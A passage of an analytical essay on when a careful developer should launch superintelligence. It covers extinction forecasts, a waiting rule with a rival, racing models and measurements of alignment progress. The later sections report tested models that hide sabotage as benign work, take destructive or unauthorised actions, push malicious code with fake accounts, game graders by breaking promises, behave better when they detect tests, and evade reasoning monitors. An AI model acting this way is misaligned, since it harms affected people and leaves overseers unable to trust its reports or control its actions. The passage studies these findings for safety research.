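The two tournament groups give similar yearly rates for a non-AI catastrophe, 0.12% and 0.094%, and the difference could easily be noise. Their extinction rates differ by a factor of five. On non-AI dangers, they mainly disagree about how often a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives a rough estimate of that fraction. For nuclear weapons, it is about 1 in 15 for the experts and 1 in 54 for the superforecasters. For engineered pathogens, it is about 1 in 3 for the experts and 1 in 80 for the superforecasters.

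One argument that extinction is very unlikely is that a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone. To reduce 8 billion people to fewer than 5,000, it must leave fewer than one survivor in 1.6 million. *Extinction of the human species* calls this "a very high bar" and finds no plausible direct route to it from nuclear war or climate change. In one of the most pessimistic models of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, a war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people and leaves about 3 billion alive. A rival team of modellers expects much less smoke. Disease may have killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but the same death rate worldwide would leave 800 million survivors. Tournament forecasters added that a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere,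 and that the Arctic tundra and remote Pacific islands would be unlikely targets.

The opposing case relies more on what people may soon be able to build than on past disasters. Ord argues that very few people want to kill everyone, but as biotechnology gets easier, more people could try, and the chance that one of them wants to also grows. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve-agent attacks, hoped to kill everyone except its own members and tried to make a weapon from anthrax.

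New organisms might also do more harm than natural diseases can. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in every known organism. They feared that such bacteria could get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural predators to stop them spreading.

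Remote survivors are a much better safeguard against extinction from war than from mirror bacteria. A missile has to be aimed at an island, whereas a self-spreading organism might get there without anyone intending it, and could destroy the survivors' food as well. In line with this, Ord estimates that engineered pandemics are more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters, however, thought extinction by 2100 was about seven times as likely from nuclear weapons as from engineered pathogens. They left no written arguments that might explain why, because the pathogen questions were kept out of the team discussions. Still, mirror bacteria don't exist, and knowing that a danger is possible is little help in estimating its yearly rate. *Extinction of the human species* accepts that engineered organisms could pose unprecedented risks, but cites an earlier assessment that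 put the likelihood of full extinction from them as "extremely low".

Ord's estimate differs from the forecasters' partly because of definitions. The tournament's extinction question excludes a permanent collapse of civilization with survivors. Such a collapse also counts under the impersonal aim, so for someone who accepts the superforecasters' judgment, 0.008% a year is close to a minimum. The rate would rise towards their 0.094% for catastrophes if most disasters on that scale permanently prevented recovery. Ord knows of no "solid story" of how nuclear war with present arsenals could prevent recovery, which suggests a figure nearer the bottom of that range, at least for war. A lasting world dictatorship might kill too few people to count under either tournament question, so its risk would need to be added.

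Taken at face value, Ord's 0.077% a year is about twice the experts' 0.040% and ten times the superforecasters' 0.008%. The gap between Ord and the superforecasters is wider for nuclear war and engineered pandemics alone, the two human-caused dangers other than AI that both Ord and the tournament estimated separately. Ord's combined figure for those two is 0.035% a year, about 32 times the superforecasters' 0.0011%.

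## The risk that a less careful developer goes first

A developer that delays its launch also gives rivals time to launch first. This counts against waiting only to the extent that a rival's launch would be more dangerous than the developer's own launch on the same day. If the two would be equally safe, humanity's chance of survival is the same whoever launches.

Suppose a developer's launch would carry an 18% risk of catastrophe and a rival's would carry a 30% risk. If the developer waits a year, a 10% chance that the rival goes first in that time adds about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, a tenth of the 12-point difference. Waiting is still worthwhile if another year of research would remove a tenth of the developer's own risk, or 1.8 points.

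### The waiting rule with a rival

The rule below is a new extension of Binder's model, not a published result. It adds the rival hazard c, the yearly rate of a rival launch, and the risk q of that launch. If the careful developer plans to launch after t years, humanity's chance of success is

W(t) = ∫₀ᵗ c(1 − q) exp(−(λ + c)u) du + exp(−(λ + c)t) × (1 − p(t))

The integral is the chance that the rival launches before year t and succeeds. The other term is the chance that neither a rival nor a background catastrophe comes first, times the chance that the planned launch goes well. Differentiating W shows that waiting pays while

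−p′(t) > λ(1 − p) + c(q − p)

The left side is the safety that research adds in a year. On the right, λ(1 − p) is the loss from waiting in Binder's model, and c(q − p) is the extra loss from the rival. When q equals p, the extra loss is zero and the rule reduces to Binder's. If the rival's launch would be safer, c(q − p) is negative, which is a reason to wait longer.

If research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year and q stays fixed, the launch threshold is

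p* = (λ + cq) / (r + λ + c)

This is a weighted average of Binder's threshold, λ/(λ + r), and the rival's risk q. The weights are λ + r and c, so a more imminent rival moves the threshold closer to q but never past it. Launching something more dangerous than a reckless rival's technology therefore gains nothing, even for someone certain that the rival will launch tomorrow.

The table shows the threshold for Binder's example, in which the background hazard is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the risk each year. Without a rival, the threshold is 0.94%.

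| Risk of the rival's launch (q) | c = 2% a year | c = 10% a year | c = 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.97% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 10.2% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 8.7% | 24.7% | 41.4% |

A 2% yearly chance of being overtaken by a developer with a 50% chance of causing a disaster raises the threshold to 8.7%, about as much as a tenfold increase in the background hazard would. With such a rival, the threshold can also depend very little on the disputed background hazard. If c is 10% and q is 20%, replacing the superforecasters' non-AI extinction rate of 0.008% a year with Ord's 0.077% raises the threshold only from 9.8% to 10.1%.

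The threshold depends heavily on whether the rival's launch also gets safer with time. If q stays at 30% and c is 10% a year, the threshold is 15%. If the rival's risk stays at one and a half times the developer's own, because both benefit from the same research, the threshold is only 1.8%. If the rival's risk is always twice the developer's, waiting is pointless once c exceeds about 10.6%, because the chance of being overtaken then adds more risk than the research removes.

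### How far ahead the leader is

The length of a lead depends on who is deciding to wait. For a single company, the closest rival may be in the same city. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which developer is ahead, and puts any lead at a few months. A government that can slow all its companies at once only has to worry about foreign ones. The national lead of four to eight months that Gan quotes is an August 2026 estimate of America's lead over China, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

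Other measurements give similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

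Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were closer. From January 2026, they lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. This lag matters for q as well as c, since an open-weight model can reach developers far less careful than the company that built it.

Converting a capability gap into months is less exact than these figures make it seem. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on the index. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months, not four. Epoch also compares the gap to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

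The lead also varies with the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, beat every American model in a test of front-end coding, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, where The Decoder reports that some American models scored close to 90%. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest frontier models.

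Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The trend line is the better guide, because it draws on many tests and because Fedasiuk's conclusion fits badly with the results in mathematics and hacking. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. All these comparisons use released models, but companies' unreleased models would decide a race to superintelligence.

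### What happens if the leader stops

If the leading developer halts, its rivals have less to copy. The AI Futures Project attributes much of China's progress to algorithms discovered in America and to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). It therefore estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, even though America's present lead is four to eight months.

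How much a halt would lengthen the catch-up time depends on how much Chinese companies copy American models. US agencies have accused six of them of training on those models, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also see other explanations for the companies' progress, including more efficient methods. If efficiency explains most of the progress, a halt would slow China less, and an estimate of one year would be too long.

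Theft could shorten a lead much more suddenly. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage than racing would.

Computing power is the strongest reason to expect a longer catch-up time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. In an example from Gan, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. By that rule, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would take about 2.7 times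 as long to do the same research. The national totals are a crude guide, since one company could concentrate its country's chips on a single project.

The chip gap also depends on policy and enforcement. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. A government that wants time for safety research can therefore lower c through export controls as well as negotiation.

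### Why a lead is not a hazard rate

A lead of eight months means that a rival needs eight months to match the leader's present systems, and nobody can launch a superintelligence with those yet. After catching up, the rival would have to keep improving its systems, and it might then decide to wait as well. An eight-month lead therefore doesn't imply a rate of one rival launch every eight months.

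The difference is largest for an early pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, about a year and a half separates AI that fully automates programming from AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. If the United States stopped at the earlier milestone, China would need a year to reach it and, even at full speed, another year and a half to reach the later one. If the United States stopped with a finished superintelligence ready to launch, its only margin would be the year China needed to catch up. The late pause that Bostrom prefers therefore comes when c is highest. But an early pause may use up the lead that a late one would need.

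How the risk changes over time also matters. A constant c means the rival is as likely to launch tomorrow as on any later day. A developer with a lead, however, has almost no chance of being overtaken at first and a high chance later. Gan treats the lead as a strict deadline, using the one-year estimate to limit how late the leader may reach any level of capability.

These assumptions can give opposite advice even when the rival's average launch date is the same. Take Binder's example with an initial risk of 20%, and add a rival with a 30% risk. If the rival will launch in exactly one year, the careful developer should launch just before then, which raises the chance of success from 80% to 81.9%. If the rival could launch at any time, at a constant rate with an average wait of one year, the threshold is 27%. The developer's risk is already below that, so it should launch immediately. Waiting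 a year would lower the chance of success to 74.4%, because the rival would probably go first.

Real uncertainty about when a rival will launch is somewhere between a fixed date and a constant rate. If the rival is equally likely to launch at any time between 6 and 18 months from now, c is zero for six months, then jumps to 1 a year and reaches 2 a year by month 12. The waiting rule still holds with the current value of c. Under it, the developer in this example would wait six months and launch just before the rival could be ready.

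More rivals make the danger greater, but their rates add up only if they act independently. Three independent rivals at 5% a year each give a c of 15%. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones. But companies that depend on the same scarce chips and copy the same American models are not independent, because one export rule or security improvement could slow them all.

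With several rivals, q is an average of their launch risks, weighted toward those likely to launch sooner. If being less careful helps a developer go faster, the first to launch will tend to be more dangerous than the typical rival.

### How dangerous the rival's launch would be

Evidence on q is much weaker than evidence on leads. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, graded seven AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each received an F. The reviewers relied heavily on published policies and disclosures, which Chinese companies have less reason to produce, so the grades may exaggerate the difference in caution. No company scored above a D on planning for existential safety, the category most relevant to q.

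The AI Futures Project gives a worked example, which it does not present as a firm estimate. In it, a full-speed race through the last stages of development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation that uses up some of the American lead without losing it reduces the risk to about 40%. If China would race at full speed with the same 75% risk, being overtaken by China would raise the risk by about 35 percentage points. A 10% chance per year of being overtaken would then add about 3.5 percentage points of risk per year.

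The same figures also undermine a common argument for racing, that a less careful country will win otherwise. An American launch after a full-speed race would carry a 75% risk, so winning the race improves the odds of survival only if the rival's launch would be even more dangerous. The AI Futures Project also thinks China might follow an American slowdown because it, too, wants safe development. And a country with less computing power might go through the last stages more slowly, which could make its launch less dangerous than an American one at full speed.

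How a developer waits can also change q. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work towards less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. If the rules exempt national security, the work might move to military projects with less outside oversight and perhaps weaker safety research. A pause could therefore leave fewer but more dangerous rivals.

### What competition does to caution

So far p and q have been given numbers, but in a race they depend on what each developer expects the other to do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) model this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first superintelligence, which ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

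A team values its own successful launch at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's successful launch at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore not undercut the leader as long as

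s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. With full enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 20%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 40%.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this model. If capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the risk is 50% when two completely hostile teams don't know who is ahead, and averages 67% when they know both capabilities. A visible follower close behind forces the leader to cut safety, and the extra caution that large leads allow doesn't make up for this on average. Less enmity (e) lowers the risk in both cases, to zero without the information and 42% with it when e is 0.5. More teams raise the risk, which reaches 80% with five completely hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities.

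These percentages illustrate how incentives work and are not estimates of q. The model measures a lead in units of safety, not time, so an eight-month lead can't be entered into it. In the model, teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking, and they cannot negotiate or learn from early accidents. Gan cites two newer racing models, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh (both 2026), that also treat the rival as a strategic player. Gan's own model holds the rival's behaviour fixed.

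The waiting rule can also account for enmity, though it otherwise counts a rival's successful launch as equal to one's own. Someone who thinks a future shaped by the rival would be worth only 80% as much should replace a q of 20% with 36%, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. This adjustment can reflect reasonable fears of a lasting dictatorship, but it can also reflect mere national preference, which the impersonal aim gives no reason to include.

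Fear of a less careful rival can itself cause a race. Suppose two developers in Binder's example each have a launch risk of 20%, but each wrongly believes that the other would launch with a 50% risk and has a 10% chance of doing so in any year. Their thresholds are then 24.7%, so both want to launch immediately. If each knew that the other was just as careful, the rival would no longer affect the calculation and both would wait 29 years. Secrecy about safety work can therefore be dangerous even if, as Armstrong and colleagues argue, secrecy about capabilities sometimes helps.

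Efforts to slow the race could have a similar effect. Bostrom notes that campaigning for a pause may draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between countries. News about capabilities can also do this. Axios reports that before the release of Kimi K3, which "jolted Silicon Valley", American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

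### Agreements with rivals

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by the United States alone could gain about a year at most, but that an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a more modest start, with the United States using its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were level in AI development, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

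An agreement that lowers c can still leave a serious rival hazard, because the developers most likely to cheat or stay outside it may also be the least careful. Suppose an agreement cuts c from 50% to 2% a year but raises the average q from 20% to 50%. In Binder's example, the threshold then falls from 16.7% to 8.7%, which justifies more waiting, but far less than removing the rival altogether would.

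A collapse could also be dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that if a long agreement broke down, countries could use the chips accumulated during it for a very fast burst of development. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage this. Without a safeguard of this kind, an agreement that lowers c for ten years might be followed by a period in which both c and q are higher than they were before the agreement.

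## What measurements show about the pace of alignment research

A longer lead or an agreement between rivals gives researchers more time, but a delay model also needs r, the rate at which they use that time to make the launch safer. No experiment measures r directly. Researchers can measure how often AI systems misbehave in tests and how quickly new training methods make this misbehavior less frequent. These measurements are the closest thing to data on the pace of alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

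### AI agents as alignment researchers

The most direct measurement of speed comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned ten known failures to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (specially worded prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score before trying again. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

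The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one that a method closes:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, a model that goes from 60% honest answers to 90% has closed three quarters of the gap. They averaged this share over three to five benchmarks, with the average set to zero if any benchmark failed to improve. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they withheld one benchmark from the agents.

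For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. For sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap in the runs that tested its components.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and is therefore partly due to luck.

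The agents mostly refined methods that human researchers had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on one known approach, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same family of training techniques. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29%, though each figure comes from a single run. The experiment shows how fast agents can exploit existing knowledge about failures that already have benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast the field finds new approaches.

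### From small models to stronger ones

The agents trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier system. Their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, they spent a week each on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten failures together.

An earlier experiment gives reason not to extrapolate much further. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, roughly the position humans would be in when supervising a superintelligence. The agents outperformed human researchers. But according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* (2026), the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to its production model Claude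 Sonnet.

Chen and colleagues came closer to the real problem by having a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's score to 65% in a simulated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

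The teacher and pupil models were close in capability, however. They scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, a gap of about seven weeks of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI calculates for the frontier. The early version had also received some alignment training. The result suggests that each generation of AI might help to align the next, but errors could accumulate over a chain of such steps, and nobody has tested a long chain.

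Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability as models advance, because some dangerous failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. An agent that has to wait days for each result can't try the hundreds of ideas it could test if it got a score every half hour.

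### Misbehaviour from one model generation to the next

Another way to measure progress is to compare misbehaviour rates across successive models. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Failure First lists figures from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview alongside those for the earlier Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

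| Behaviour in tests | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in a production environment | 8.2% (Opus 4.6) | 0.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| Hacking through a graphical interface | 24.0% (Opus 4.6) | 13.3% (Mythos Preview) |
| Reasoning about sabotage but presenting the work as benign | 5% (Opus 4.6) | 65% (Mythos Preview) |
| Going beyond the authorised target | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

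The first row shows a tenfold drop in misbehaviour over one generation, but the third shows that the newer model was far more likely to hide sabotage in a different test. The third row covers a narrower situation. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the 65% applies only to cases where a model had already reasoned about sabotage and was continuing with it. The institute doesn't know what caused the increase.

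OpenAI's fall from 48% to zero is also less decisive than it looks. The company built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it had a strong reason to train against that particular failure. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical forum post, calls the pattern "whack-a-mole" and notes that other safety flags were about as common as before. It also cites tests by UK AISI in which Astra took malicious actions up to 12% of the time when the rules on internet access were ambiguous. Even a test with no failures doesn't establish that the failure rate is zero, since by the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a rate of 1%.

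Even simple rates can change after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found that, on Astra's launch day, OpenAI lowered the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Within hours, Astra's apparent improvement over Sol rose from a factor of 2.9 to 4.7.

### Replays of an incident

Testing several models in the same situation gives a cleaner comparison. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. The model submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

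In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for UK AISI without internet access. They summarised the original run up to just before the attack, then let each model continue from there while a simulator responded to its actions. They also edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. After they added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

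Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. The replays don't resolve this for GPT-6 Astra either, because the team left out its results after it recognised the simulation too often.

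Test awareness could make a model appear safer with no change in its real behaviour. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and never attacks when it recognises one. If it recognises none of the tests, researchers measure an attack rate of 10%. If a later version recognises nine in ten, they measure 1%, although both versions are equally dangerous outside tests.

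Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain every improvement. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports internal signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. If it misbehaved in none of those, its measured 0.8% rate of destructive actions would imply a true rate of 1.1%, still far below its predecessor's 8.2%. The true rate would be higher if the model mainly recognised the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved.

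### Training that makes the problem worse

Ordinary capability training can also make models less trustworthy. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what it thinks the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency at four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training.

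Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Early in training, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of believing that the grader wanted the task finished grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

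A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, gave a similar result. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend was unclear in some of them. The 87% rate does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which received safety training. But if continued training makes this failure more common, safety research has to offset that increase before the transition risk can fall.

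Reward-seeking also makes alignment tests less informative, because a reward-seeking model will behave well whenever the situation looks like a test of good behaviour. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed them to try.

### Safety scores that track capability

Some safety scores improve simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of a large set of language models a general capability score and checked how closely it correlated with the models' safety scores. The correlation was strong for popular benchmarks of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, so a developer could present ordinary capability gains on them as safety progress. It was weaker for resistance to jailbreaks, and more capable models scored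 as less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge.

Later tests tried to separate gains in safety from gains in capability. MASK, a deception benchmark that Ren and other researchers published in 2025, compares what a model states under pressure with what it states otherwise, so a model can't raise its score just by knowing more facts. Chen and colleagues went further by comparing each model with itself before and after a fix. Comparisons between model generations lack this control, because the later model is usually more capable as well as differently trained.

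In a delay model, r includes only the gains that depend on waiting. If superintelligence will understand instructions better than today's models, that benefit will come whenever it is launched, so p0 should already include it.

### Choosing what to work on

Agents can improve a score quickly once someone has chosen the right one, but much of alignment research is deciding which problems matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can help with that. Ten safety researchers rated research proposals, and the study used 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently and clearly preferred one proposal. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a result between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. The other frontier models tested all scored within that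 range.

The estimated accuracy of human experts was 77%, but that figure comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear preferences. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that Fable 5 used little computing power, which probably isn't enough for a considered opinion. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody has checked which proposals would have lowered any risk.

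Even so, the 53% figure complicates estimates of r. The value of a year's delay depends on which projects researchers pursue during it, and here experienced people working alone barely agreed on which of two proposals was better.

### From failure rates to transition risk

None of these experiments shows how much of the transition risk comes from the failures it measures. Let w be that share, and suppose a method cuts those failures by a factor of k. If everything else stays the same, the new transition risk is

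p0 × (1 − w + w/k)

Suppose 30% of the risk comes from failures that a method cuts tenfold. The measured failure rate falls by 90%, but the total risk falls by only 27%, because the other 70% of the risk is unaffected. An initial risk of 20% becomes 14.6%. A second tenfold cut in the same failures would lower it only to 14.1%, and eliminating them would leave 14%.

Reasonable arguments support both a large w and a small one. The ten failures in Chen and colleagues' experiment include deception and power-seeking, which are central to most accounts of how an AI might take over. But their target for power-seeking was a model with 3 billion parameters that took covert or harmful actions to gain advantages it didn't need. A superintelligence might seek power for reasons and by means that no such model can reveal. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* found no sabotage in three Claude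 models but cautions that a model might misbehave only when it is confident of success. Tests could entirely miss misbehavior of this kind.

The formula also assumes that the risk from a failure is proportional to its measured rate. If a system had 1,000 independent opportunities to take a fatal action and took 8% of them, disaster would be practically certain. Cutting the rate to 0.8% would still leave a 99.97% chance of at least one fatal action. Safeguards can make risk fall faster than the failure rate. If disaster required both a harmful action and a monitor that missed it, and the two were independent, cutting each rate tenfold would cut the risk a hundredfold.

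### What yearly rate the data support

Converting the fastest results directly into a yearly rate gives an unrealistic figure. If agents could close 85% of the remaining gap every two days, r would be about 346 a year, and the risk would practically vanish within weeks. But the agents' scores levelled off, and a fix that has already been applied cannot close more of the gap.

A more careful calculation still leaves g, the share of the transition risk that a year of waiting removes, almost unconstrained. Suppose a year of research cuts all the measured failures tenfold. If those failures account for 30% of the transition risk (w = 30%), g is 27%. If they account for 5%, g is 4.5%. If capability training also makes the other 95% of the risk 5% larger, the total rises slightly, so g is just below zero. The experiments are compatible with all of these values, so they don't support any particular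 yearly rate for the transition risk.

Measurements of alignment research do provide evidence about the shape of the decline in risk. Where a failure has good benchmarks, research can reduce it in days or weeks, but this lowers the total risk by at most w, and further progress depends on failures that are harder to measure. This pattern fits an early drop followed by slower gains better than the steady exponential decline in Binder's model. The size of the drop and the later pace have to be estimated by judgment. In Gan's scenario, for instance, safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months if it gets all of a developer's computing power, a rate Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's opinions about the risk.

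## Expert judgments of the initial risk and of what a year of delay removes

Delay models take both the initial risk, p0, and the yearly rate for the transition risk from expert judgment, since experiments can't yet supply the rate. Almost nobody has estimated p0, which is the risk of a launch today, and the published figures cover different events and periods.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart ran the best-known survey in 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One of their questions was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other wordings produced medians of up to 10%.

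The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A decision-maker who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since it is then the overall chance of catastrophe. In Binder's example, using the mean instead of the median would lengthen the best wait by about 11 years.

The question doesn't specify a date, a mechanism or how capable the AI would be. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objects to all three omissions. Katja Grace replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey does serve that purpose, but the omissions are a problem for anyone who wants to use the answer as p0, because a researcher who expects superintelligence never to arrive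 could answer 0% and still think launching one would be extremely dangerous.

Another survey question avoids this problem by asking respondents to assume that AI can outperform humans at every task. Under that assumption, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. This is closer to p0, although respondents could still imagine a launch decades away, after a lot of safety research.

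Answers also depend heavily on who is in the sample. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to a self-selected audience and changes in the wording. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals. Three quarters of the group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Those models learned from human writing, so their answer adds little to the human opinions already published.

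### Individual forecasts

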